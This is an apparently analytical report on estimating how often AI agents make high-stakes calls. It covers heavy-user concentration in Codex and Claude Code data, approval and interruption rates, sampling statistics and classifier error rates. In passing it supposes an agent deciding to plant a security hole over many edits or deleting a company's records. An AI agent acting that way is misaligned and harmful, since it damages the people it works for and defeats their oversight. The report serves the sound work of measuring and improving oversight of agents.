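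A long task also isn't necessarily high-stakes. An agent might do the equivalent of eight hours of human work on a harmless game, or delete a company's records in seconds. The result is evidence that people give agents larger tasks, but it doesn't show what permissions they grant.

### Choosing a unit

A company might have two agents, one with permission to edit files and the other with permission to make payments. In a month, the first makes 10,000 edits across 100 tasks, and the second makes one payment in one task. Payments then account for 0.01% of the actions, about 1% of the tasks and half of the permissions granted.

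Actions are the right unit for errors that can happen at any step, such as deleting the wrong line or paying the wrong account. The file-editing agent's 10,000 actions give it 10,000 chances to make such an error, but that doesn't make its work more dangerous overall. If 1 action in 10,000 goes wrong, and a bad edit costs $10 while a bad payment costs $100,000, the single payment carries as much expected harm as all 10,000 edits together. Researchers therefore need to count actions separately by severity.

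Tasks or sessions are better units to count when an agent makes one decision to misbehave and carries it out over many steps. An agent that sets out to plant a security hole might spread the work over 200 edits. Treating these as 200 independent chances to misbehave would greatly exaggerate how many decisions it made.

Researchers have to use the same unit for the frequency and the propensity rate, whichever unit they choose. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulated sessions of 50 calls each, and the model makes one bad call in each of 10 sessions. The propensity rate is 1% per session but 0.02% per call. Multiplying the number of high-stakes calls in real use by 1% would overstate the expected misbehaviour fiftyfold.

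Deployments are the natural unit for counting permissions. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of and where it operates. A developer might make that decision once for millions of calls. A regulator who wants to know how many companies let agents make payments without approval should therefore count deployments, including those that have not yet made a payment.

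## How concentrated agent use is in a few heavy users

The choice between counting users and counting calls matters because agent use varies enormously from user to user. A *heavy user* is a person, account or customer whose agent use is many times the median. The published figures, most of which come from AI companies describing their own customers, suggest that heavy users produce a large part of all agent activity.

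### OpenAI's study of Codex

The most detailed evidence, like the figures on eight-hour tasks, comes from Johnston and colleagues' study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They compared individual users (with free or paid personal accounts), organisational users (with business or enterprise accounts) and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI's workers can use Codex without limits and know the models unusually well, so Johnston and colleagues treat them as a preview of future use rather than a typical workforce.

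Automated classifiers labelled the requests, so the researchers didn't read any messages. Some results come from random samples of users, such as a 3% sample for the growth in different kinds of user and a 4% sample for the mix of tasks. Sampling users avoids the size bias of a sample of calls, which would over-represent heavy users.

The table below compares Codex's share of users with its share of output, out of the combined totals for Codex and ChatGPT over the 28 days to June 11, 2026. Output is measured in *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model generates.

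| Population | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users therefore generated, through Codex alone, about a sixth of all individual users' output. The average Codex user generated at least about 20 times as much output on Codex as the average active user did on ChatGPT. For organisational users, the same calculation gives about 10 times.

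The pattern also appears within occupations. OpenAI has good data on job titles for some of its organisational customers, and an AI model sorted these titles into groups. Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens but 17.6% of all legal workers' combined tokens. For engineers, the figures were 26.8% and 88.3%.

The percentages in each pair differ because workers who use Codex generate far more tokens than the rest. If each worker used only one of the two products, the 1.9% of legal workers who use Codex would produce 17.6% of the tokens, so each would generate, on average, about 11 times as many tokens as a colleague who uses ChatGPT. For engineers, the ratio is about 21. These ratios are rough because real workers mix the two products.

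Even at OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, its share of the average worker's tokens differs from its share of the company's total. OpenAI says Codex accounts for more than 85% of the former and 99.8% of the latter.

Token counts, like task length, are a poor measure of consequences. The division between Codex and ChatGPT also doesn't match the division between agents and chatbots. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Some people the study counts as ChatGPT users were therefore also using an agent, at least in a broad sense.

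### Differences among people who use agents

The comparison with ChatGPT shows that people who use Codex generate far more output than people who don't, but it doesn't show how unequal output is among Codex users. The best evidence for that is how long agents run for each person.

At OpenAI, the median worker who used Codex on June 11 had it running for 2.5 hours that day. Workers at the 99th percentile, a level only 1% of users exceed, had recently been running it for about 71 hours a day. The total can exceed 24 hours because Johnston and colleagues add up the time of agents running in parallel, so 71 hours is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. The total also includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as when an agent waits for a tool to finish.

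The median and the 99th percentile give only a rough idea of how much of the total the heaviest users account for. If running times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits quantities such as incomes, with a median of 2.5 hours and a 99th percentile of 71, the top 1% of users would account for about 19% of all running time and the top 10% for about 56%. The true shares could be higher or lower, depending on how far the very heaviest users are above 71 hours. They could also differ over a month, because someone who runs dozens of agents one day may run few the next.

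Much of the heaviest use comes from people who run several agents at once. In the week before June 11, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more running at some point, and only 10.7% never had more than one. Outside OpenAI, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never ran two at once. These figures are based on each user's peak for the week, and agents counted as simultaneous if their work overlapped for 30 seconds, so the figures don't show how long anyone ran several agents. Still, a person running five agents can watch each one only part of the time.

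Johnston and colleagues found that daily running times were substantially lower outside OpenAI, but use there isn't necessarily more even. Most outside users don't use Codex at all, so a small minority would account for all the use even if its members used Codex in fairly similar amounts.

The 71 hours also exclude work that people start from a batch script instead of by typing a request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also leaves out non-interactive use, even though such use is "a substantial share of activity". A script can start agents all night without anyone typing, so these exclusions probably remove some of the heaviest users' activity and some of the least supervised activity.

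### Concentration among companies and projects

A few companies also use AI far more intensively than the rest. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, firms in the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

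If all firms had the same number of active users, and the lower nine-tenths averaged the same output per user as the middle tenth, the top tenth would have produced about 48% of all tokens in June, up from 22% in January. But firms differ greatly in size and are ranked by output per user, so the top tenth could be mostly small firms with a much lower share of the total. OpenAI also regroups the firms every month, so the top tenth in June may not contain the same firms as in January.

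A public dataset of coding sessions is even more concentrated. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, the shared stores in which programmers keep a project's code. About 16% of the sessions came from a single repository, roughly 130 times the average for the others. That repository belongs to Entire.io, which makes the tool that recorded the sessions. A company is likely to use its own product heavily, so this figure is weak evidence about agent use in general. It also isn't a figure for one person, since many developers may work in one repository. It does show how much of a large sample can come from one source.

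Outside coding, evidence is thinner. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, AI search company Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. It found that people who started using Comet earlier were more likely to adopt the agent and use it actively. According to a summary of the study, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Perplexity AI Agent Adoption Reaches 57%*, the period after the browser's general release accounted for 60% of the agent's adopters but only 50% of the queries to it. The 40% who adopted it before the release therefore made at least half of all queries. This imbalance is mild and arises partly because early adopters had more time to make queries, but comparing two such large groups could hide much greater differences between individuals.

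Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures for its customers. Its autonomy study covers tool calls from thousands of customers but doesn't report how many came from each. Its study of coding sessions covers about 1.7 sessions per person, but that average depends mainly on what fraction of sessions Anthropic sampled. If it had sampled one session in a million, almost everyone in the sample would appear once, however unequal their use was.

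### Do heavy users also grant more permission?

Heavy users would account for the same share of high-stakes use as of all use if they used their agents exactly as other people do. Their share of high-stakes use would be larger if they gave agents more access or watched them less closely.

In OpenAI's data on firms, 21% of active users at firms in the top tenth use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugins can connect an agent to a company's data, such as its customer database, and to tools that act on that data, so heavier use and wider access seem to go together. But some plugins may only let an agent read data, and the figures don't separate those from plugins that let it change something. OpenAI also says the leading firms set clear rules on what agents can access and how people review riskier decisions, but it doesn't say how many do.

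Most of the evidence about supervision comes from Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. Anthropic found that full auto-approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%.

Anthropic presents these as effects of experience, but the most experienced people in the data were also heavy users. The analysis covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged at least about five a day.

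The increase could have happened without individuals becoming more trusting. People comfortable with auto-approval from the start may have been more likely to keep using Claude Code, while more cautious people left before they reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also points out that manual approval is the default for new users, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they wanted. The people with the most sessions still approved the fewest actions by hand, and that matters more than the cause for estimating concentration.

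One interpretation is that heavy users expose themselves to more harm. Suppose they run half of all sessions and use full auto-approval in 40% of them, while everyone else does so in 20%. Heavy users would then account for two-thirds of fully auto-approved sessions. Interrupting an agent is also a weaker safeguard than approving its actions, because the interruption comes after the agent has started to act. Someone who interrupts an agent that is deleting files may save only the files it hasn't yet deleted.

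Experienced users' higher rate of interruptions per turn may also be misleading, because their turns may contain more actions. Anthropic had Claude rate how much expertise users showed at the task in each session. Each prompt set off about five actions in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users would interrupt about once in every 100 actions (5% ÷ 5) and experienced users about once in every 133 (9% ÷ 12).

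Anthropic instead favours the interpretation that experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, not on approving every action.

More recent data support part of this argument, since approving each action may involve little supervision. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, which the company takes to mean that many people click through them by reflex. The approval rate would also be high if nearly all the requests were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to exercise judgement about larger decisions. If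 people who approve by hand rarely look closely, those who switch to auto-approval lose less protection than the change from 20% to 40% suggests.

The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which suggests someone was following the work. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically that the agent was about to do something dangerous, although some corrections may have prevented harm. Experienced people may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

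Baumann and colleagues recorded both how often people intervened and what happened to the code. In 41% of their sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Users in these sessions objected to the agent's work about as often as others did, after roughly 46% of prompts, and interrupted it at similar rates. Yet a scan of the resulting code found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. So groups of users who intervene about equally often can let through flaws at very different rates. Less careful supervision may explain the gap, but the two kinds of session may also involve different projects.

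Neither interpretation of the Claude Code data is established, and both could be true of different people. As Anthropic acknowledges, software is also unusually well suited to supervision by monitoring, because people can test code before they release it. A person who lets an agent send payments and watches the results can't test the payments first.

Newer figures show that running without approval is common, but Anthropic doesn't break them down by how much people use the product. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Auto-approval will also be a weaker sign of users' choices from now on. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have started in a mode where a classifier reviews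 each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, unless the user or employer has chosen another setting.

### The missing figure

No published figure shows how concentrated high-stakes use is. The studies measure tokens, running time, sessions or queries. The data on approval show how closely people supervise an agent, but not whether it could do serious harm.

High-stakes use could be more or less concentrated than agent use in general. Suppose 1% of customers make half of all tool calls. If their calls are twice as likely as other customers' to be high-stakes, they make two-thirds of the high-stakes calls. That might happen if the firms that use agents most are also the ones that connect them to live systems. But if their calls are only a tenth as likely as other customers' to be high-stakes, they make about 9% of the high-stakes calls. That might happen if the heaviest users mostly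 run long, repetitive coding jobs while hospitals and banks make a few consequential calls each.

Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few customers, which makes the most concentrated uses especially hard to find. A dangerous use that only two or three companies had adopted would not appear in the published clusters, even if those companies made thousands of such calls. A provider could publish the share of high-stakes calls that come from its top 1% of customers without naming them or describing what they do.

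## What a few heavy users do to a frequency estimate

A frequency estimate can be just as reliable when a few users make most of the calls. Suppose a provider handles a billion tool calls in a month, and one customer makes half of them. If researchers draw a million calls at random, about 500,000 will come from that customer, which is the correct proportion. Each draw has the same chance of being high-stakes, independent of the others, so the ordinary confidence interval is valid however concentrated use is.

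Anthropic drew its 998,481 tool calls this way. It found that 0.8% of them were irreversible, and the random error in that figure is about 0.02 percentage points either way. Labelling errors aside, that margin is correct for Anthropic's public API in the months it sampled.

Heavy use by a few customers widens the error when researchers sample users instead of calls, because the sample may happen to include or miss a very heavy user. It also widens the error when someone applies the estimate to other users or other months. A customer who made half of the calls in January may leave in March, and another provider may have no customer like that.

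The same distinction applies to other grouped data. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that a survey's margin of error needs adjusting for groups only if the sampling left some groups out. They simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 groups, with an effect of +1 in half of the groups and −1 in the rest. They then sampled 1% of the units at random. The ordinary *standard error* (the typical size of the random error, about half the margin of a 95% interval) was 0.004, and the adjusted one was 0.100. When they repeated the draw 10,000 times, the ordinary intervals were accurate and the adjusted ones were far too wide.

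### The design effect

When researchers sample users, a second call from the same user adds less information than a call from someone new. The *design effect* measures this loss by dividing the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) by the variance that the same number of independent calls would give.

Let user i make nᵢ of the N calls in the sample, and let f be the frequency of high-stakes calls. Count each call as 1 if it is high-stakes and 0 if it isn't, so that each has a variance of f(1 − f). Let r be the correlation between two calls by the same user, and assume that calls by different users are uncorrelated. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the calls plus the covariances of all pairs that share a user:

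variance of the total = f(1 − f) × [N + r × Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)]

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the estimated frequency:

variance of the estimate = f(1 − f)/N × [1 + (m − 1)r], where m = Σ nᵢ² ÷ N

The variance for N independent calls would be f(1 − f)/N, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

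The number m is a size-weighted mean. It is the average number of calls made by the user behind a randomly chosen call, and it can be far above the ordinary mean. If 99 users make 10 calls each and one makes 9,010, the ordinary mean is 100 but m is about 8,100. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that putting the ordinary mean into the formula leads researchers to collect too little data. They recommend allowing for unequal groups once the standard deviation of group size exceeds 23% of the mean, and in this example it is nearly 900%.

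The correlation r is 0 if a user's calls are no more alike than calls by different users, and 1 if every user makes either only high-stakes calls or none. For example, if 14% of users make high-stakes calls 5.8% of the time and the others never do, the overall frequency is 0.8% and r is 0.05.

Even a small r matters when users make many calls. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) makes this point about economic data, where the same formula is called the Moulton factor. In a sample of one million calls with m = 20,000 and r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19,999 × 0.05 ≈ 1,001, and the effective sample size is about 1,000. For a frequency of 0.8%, the margin of error grows from 0.02 percentage points to about 0.55. The values of m and r are assumptions, since no AI company appears to have published either.

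A thousand independent calls would contain only about eight high-stakes ones. With so few, a more exact interval is asymmetric, running from about 0.35% to 1.6%. According to *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025), estimating a rare probability p to within 10% takes roughly 480/p independent observations, which is 60,000 when p is 0.8%.

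The table shows the effective size of a million-call sample for other values of m and r.

| m | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 334,000 | 91,000 | 25,000 |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 9,900 | 2,500 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

The range for r comes from another field. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though they vary very widely. A company's agent may repeat one kind of call all day, so r could be higher for agents than for students in a seminar group.

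Researchers who test language models have a similar problem when they score several answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing such tests, cites work by Miller showing that adjusting for this can more than triple standard errors, a design effect above nine. In the million-call example, the standard error grows about 32-fold.

Anthropic made this kind of adjustment in its study of about 400,000 coding sessions, clustering some standard errors by user and basing some intervals on the number of distinct accounts. The adjustment probably mattered little, because the sample averaged only 1.7 sessions per person. Even with 10 sessions per person, a within-person correlation of 0.05 would give a design effect of 1.45.

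A margin of 0.55 points would suit a claim about a completely new set of users drawn from the same pool. For a claim about the same provider's next month, that margin would probably be too wide because many of the same customers will still be there, and the 0.02-point margin would be too narrow because some will have left.

### The effective number of users

The *effective number of users* summarises concentration in one figure. If user i makes a share sᵢ of the calls, it is

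K = 1 ÷ Σ sᵢ²

If 100 users each make 1% of the calls, K is 100. If one user makes half of the calls and 1,000 others split the rest equally, K is about 4.

K equals N/m, so the million-call example has an effective 50 users. As N grows with the same users, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of K/r, which in the example is 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000. Drawing ten million calls instead of one million would barely change it.

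K can be low even if the largest user makes far less than half of the calls. If one user makes 15% of them and 1,000 others split the rest equally, K is only about 43. If r is 0.05, a sample with that mix of users is equivalent to at most about 860 independent calls, however large it is.

K will be too high if researchers define users too narrowly. If one company has fifty accounts that all run the same agent, counting them as fifty independent users would make the sample look more informative than it is. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake with American survey data. When economists group people by something smaller than a state, or don't group them at all, they find statistically significant effects of randomly generated variables far more often than they should.

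Researchers can also calculate K for high-stakes calls alone, which matters more when the context is rare. A sample could have thousands of effective users overall while a handful make most of the high-stakes calls. In Anthropic's sample, irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total, or about 8,000 calls. If a single customer made half of them, K for irreversible calls would be at most 4. As a rough guide, when researchers sample users, the standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of this K. A K of 4 would mean a standard error of about half the estimate.

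*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) describes software that reports Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald's version of this number, which also allows for differences between groups in the variables used to explain the outcome.

### When the sample misses the largest user

K describes only the users in the sample, which may not include the heaviest user. Suppose a provider's million users make a million high-stakes calls a month, and one user makes 300,000 of them. Researchers examine a random 0.1% of users, count their high-stakes calls and multiply by 1,000.

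In 99.9% of such samples, the heavy user is missing. The researchers find about 700 high-stakes calls and estimate 700,000, which is 30% too low. In the other 0.1%, they find about 300,700 and estimate 300.7 million, about 300 times the true number. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is exactly right, so it is unbiased by the usual definition. But almost anyone who runs the study once will get an estimate that is too low.

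The confidence interval doesn't reveal the error. If the other high-stakes calls are spread thinly over many users, a typical sample gives an interval of about 650,000 to 750,000. Several teams could each draw a separate sample of 0.1% of users and get wrong estimates that agree closely with each other.

Estimating a frequency instead of a count makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove the problem. If the million users make 100 million calls in total, the true frequency is 1%. A sample without the heavy user gives about 0.7%, while a sample that includes that user gives about 75% if all of the user's calls are high-stakes.

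Sampling a larger share of users helps only gradually. A 3% sample still misses the heavy user 97% of the time, and when it includes them, the estimated count is about eleven times too high. Johnston and colleagues also drew a 3% sample of Codex users, but they avoided this problem because they used it to measure growth in the number of users, which counts each person once.

### Why more data helps so slowly

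The error also shrinks slowly in the less extreme case of many large users of different sizes. A common model for such *heavy tails* is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of users who make more than x calls is proportional to x^(−α). A lower *tail exponent* α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, users with over 10,000 calls are about a sixteenth as common as users with over 1,000.

In a sample of n users, the largest typically makes about n^(1/α) times as many calls as the smallest, because beyond that size one expects to find fewer than one user. If α is between 1 and 2, the largest users dominate the random error, so the error in the total is also roughly proportional to n^(1/α). Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, use the same scaling for sums over groups of very unequal size. Dividing by n gives the error in the average per user:

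error ∝ n^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.2, the power is −1/6. Halving the error therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many users, compared with four times as many in an ordinary sample. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a million times as many, compared with a hundred.

The next table also gives the share of calls made by the top 1% of users, which in a Pareto distribution is 0.01^((α − 1)/α).

| Tail exponent α | Calls made by the top 1% of users | Data needed to halve the error |
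|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.2 | 46% | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 8 times |
| 3 | 5% | 4 times |

Nobody appears to have measured the exponent α for high-stakes calls. In the curve fitted to OpenAI workers' running times, the top 1% accounted for about 19% of the total. A Pareto distribution with that share would have an α of about 1.6. With that exponent, halving the error would take about seven times as much data. High-stakes use could have a heavier or lighter tail than running time.

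The Pareto model can't hold for arbitrarily heavy use, since there is a limit to how many calls one user can make. The ordinary fourfold rule applies only once the sample is large enough to include many users near that limit.

### Why samples understate concentration

Measuring the top users' share in a sample to find out how serious the problem is tends to give too low a figure. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated Pareto samples with α = 1.1, where the top 1%'s true share of the total is 65.8%.

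| Sample size | Average estimate of the top 1% share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 48.6% |
| 100,000 | 53.9% |
| 1 million | 58.1% |
| 100 million | 60.7% |

Most small samples contain none of the very largest users, so their estimates of the top group's share are too low. The occasional sample that does contain one isn't high enough to balance this, because a huge user adds to the total as well as to the top group, and the share can't exceed 100%. The bias is much weaker when α is close to 2.

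Concentration can seem to rise just because the sample grew. If a provider measured its top 1% share in a sample of 1,000 customers one year and a million the next, the share would rise from about 41% to 58% on average. Taleb and Douady also prove that splitting the data lowers the result, so averaging the top 1% shares of several providers would tend to understate concentration in their combined traffic.

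They suggest estimating the tail exponent α and calculating the share from it. But estimates of α also converge slowly when the tail is heavy, and errors in α don't average out in the share. If α is equally likely to be 1.3 or 1.7, the average of the two implied shares is 25%, but an α of 1.5 implies 22%.

A provider with complete logs can avoid the sampling bias by counting every customer's calls in a month. The count is exact for that month, but Taleb and Douady argue that even complete data can mislead people about the process that produced them. For example, a provider with no very large customer this year may gain one next year.

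### Resampling whole users

Researchers rarely know r, but they can estimate the error without it by resampling users. From a sample of 5,000 users, they draw 5,000 at random with replacement, so some users appear more than once and others not at all. Each time they draw a user, they include all of that user's calls. They recalculate the frequency, repeat the process thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method, the *cluster bootstrap*, accounts for how similar each user's calls are. Resampling individual calls would treat each user's calls as independent and give an interval that is far too narrow.

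The method works well when there are many users with moderate usage. It doesn't help in the missed-user example, because a user who isn't in the sample can't appear in any resample. In the rare sample that includes the heavy user, that user is absent from about 37% of resamples and appears several times in others, so the interval for the count would run from about 700,000 to 900 million. This interval would contain the true value of one million but would be too wide to be of much use.

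Heavy tails cause a more general failure. Chiang and colleagues prove that when the tail exponent of the groups' contributions is below 2, the cluster bootstrap doesn't give correct intervals, even with unlimited data. The simpler method, which adjusts the standard error for groups and multiplies it by 1.96, fails too. They calculate that a supposed 95% interval misses the truth 5.3% of the time at an exponent of 1.75, 8.7% at 1.5, and 25% at 1.25. The problem seems common in economics. They found statistical evidence of an exponent below 2 in 24 of the 31 papers they examined, all of which adjusted for groups and came from two leading journals.

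*PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) explains intuitively why summing heavy-tailed trade data by group leaves the tail as heavy as before, because a group's total is often about equal to its largest value.

One solution is to draw much smaller sets of users, perhaps 200 of the 5,000, and record how far each set's estimate falls from the full sample's, measured in that set's own standard errors. Researchers then use the spread of these distances instead of the usual 1.96. A small set will usually miss the heaviest users in the sample, much as the sample misses the heaviest users in the population, so the method reproduces the error that the bootstrap leaves out. Chiang and colleagues show that it works for exponents above 1, and researchers don't have to know the exponent. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty better but isn't narrower. The method also assumes that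 usage follows a regular pattern across users, so it wouldn't reveal a single user far heavier than anyone in the sample.

Chiang and colleagues' other method weights each group by one over its size. It works even at an exponent of 1, but it changes what researchers are estimating. In the simplest case, they get the average of users' own frequencies rather than the share of all calls that are high-stakes.

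Capping the number of calls from any one user can bias the estimate, although it reduces m. Suppose one user makes half of all calls, and 2% of that user's calls are high-stakes, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. The true frequency is 1.25%. If researchers take at most 100 calls from each of thousands of users, their estimate will be close to 0.5%.

### Including the largest users with certainty

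A provider can avoid missing its largest users by including all of them and sampling only the rest. In the missed-user example, researchers would count the heavy user's 300,000 high-stakes calls directly and estimate the other 700,000 from a 0.1% sample. The estimated total would be one million, plus or minus about 5%.

Analysts can estimate each large user's frequency from a random sample of its calls, and a few thousand can be enough. They then weight each estimate by that user's total number of calls. Unlike capping, this keeps each user's influence proportional to its actual usage.

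Including the heaviest users with certainty can greatly reduce the error even when no single user dominates. Suppose the number of calls per user follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 across a million users. If researchers estimate the total number of calls from a 1% sample of users, the standard error is typically over 20% of the total. If they also include the 1,000 heaviest users with certainty, the sample grows by only about a tenth, and the standard error falls to about 2%.

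The margin of error has to reflect this design. Abadie and colleagues show that the standard adjustment generally overstates the error when the sample includes every group, because it assumes that the sample contains only a small fraction of them. Users who are certain to be included add no error from the choice of users, so only the sampled remainder needs the adjustment. This applies to estimates for the month in question. A claim about next year is less certain, even with a complete list of this year's largest users, because that list could have been different.

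Including the important users with certainty also requires knowing who they are. A provider can rank customers by total calls from its billing records, but the customers who make the most high-stakes calls may rank much lower. If a provider's agents make only 1,000 high-stakes calls a month, one customer could make 300 of them and still be ordinary by total volume. To find such a customer, the provider needs some advance indication of risk, such as a classifier score.

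### Results with and without the largest users

A simpler check is to recalculate the estimate after removing the largest users. Suppose a million-call sample contains 8,000 high-stakes calls, and one customer made 100,000 of the calls, including 4,000 of the high-stakes ones. Removing that customer lowers the frequency from 0.8% to 0.44%. Anyone applying the figure to another provider would then know that nearly half of it depends on one customer.

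The software described in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* recalculates the result with each group left out in turn, and MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting which groups have an unusual influence on it. For rare contexts, it makes sense to remove the users with the most high-stakes calls as well as those with the most calls overall, since they may be different people.

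The customer's calls really happened, so the lower figure isn't a better estimate of the provider's own traffic. A small difference doesn't prove that the estimate is reliable either. In the missed-user example, 99.9% of samples would easily pass this check because they don't include the heavy user.

If a provider published both frequencies, anyone who knew the customer's share of calls could work out that 4% of its calls were high-stakes. The provider could reduce this risk by excluding its ten largest customers from the estimate together and publishing only the combined effect.

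## Classifier error when the thing counted is rare

The methods for dealing with heavy users all assume that someone knows which calls are high-stakes. In practice, an AI classifier usually decides, because people can't read a million calls. The classifier misses some high-stakes calls and wrongly flags some ordinary ones. When high-stakes calls are rare, the wrongly flagged calls can make up most of the count, even if they are a tiny fraction of all ordinary calls.

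### From the true frequency to the measured one

Let t be the true frequency of high-stakes calls. The classifier's *sensitivity* r is the share of high-stakes calls that it flags, and its *false positive rate* f is the share of ordinary calls that it wrongly flags. The measured frequency q is the sum of the right flags and the wrong ones:

q = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose t is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. A million calls would then divide up like this:

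| | High-stakes | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The measured frequency is 0.19%, nearly double the true frequency, and more than half of the flags are wrong. The classifier still labels 99.89% of calls correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99.9%, so overall accuracy is useless as a check here.

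Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse this problem for Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Subtracting t from q and dividing by t gives the relative error:

(q − t) ÷ t = f/t − (1 − r + f)

Missed cases can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by any amount, because f/t has no upper limit. In the example, cutting the sensitivity from 90% to 50% changes the error from +90% to +50%. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% instead changes the error from +90% to about +990%.

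The next table keeps r at 90% and f at 0.1%.

| True frequency | Measured frequency | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 101 |

The two kinds of error cancel when t = f ÷ (1 − r + f), which is about 1% here. Below that point the measured frequency is too high, and it approaches f as the context becomes rarer. A study with this classifier would report about 0.1% whether the true frequency was one call in 100,000 or one in 10 million.

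Poor sensitivity is a bigger problem when a classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes agents that handle transactions for real customers, where an AI judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and reported none in one batch. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative, which is a little too strong for large samples. If the judge is known to catch a share r of cases and flags none of n independent calls, the rule of three still gives an upper limit on the true rate of about 3/(n × r), which is five times the usual limit when r is 20%. But this requires the sensitivity for single calls or turns, and the paper reports it for defect patterns.

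### Reversing the formula

Someone who knows r and f can solve the equation for t:

t = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, which is the true frequency.

Correcting for classifier error barely changes the estimate for some common traits. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation sample of 200 skills, the classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%, so the corrected figure is 26.5%. The change is small because the missed skills and the wrongly flagged ones almost cancel. If only 0.1% of skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 5.9%, nearly sixty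 times the true share.

The corrected value is negative whenever the measured share, q, is smaller than the false positive rate, f. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier judged whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. Any measured share below 3.2% therefore gives a negative corrected value, which the researchers set to zero.

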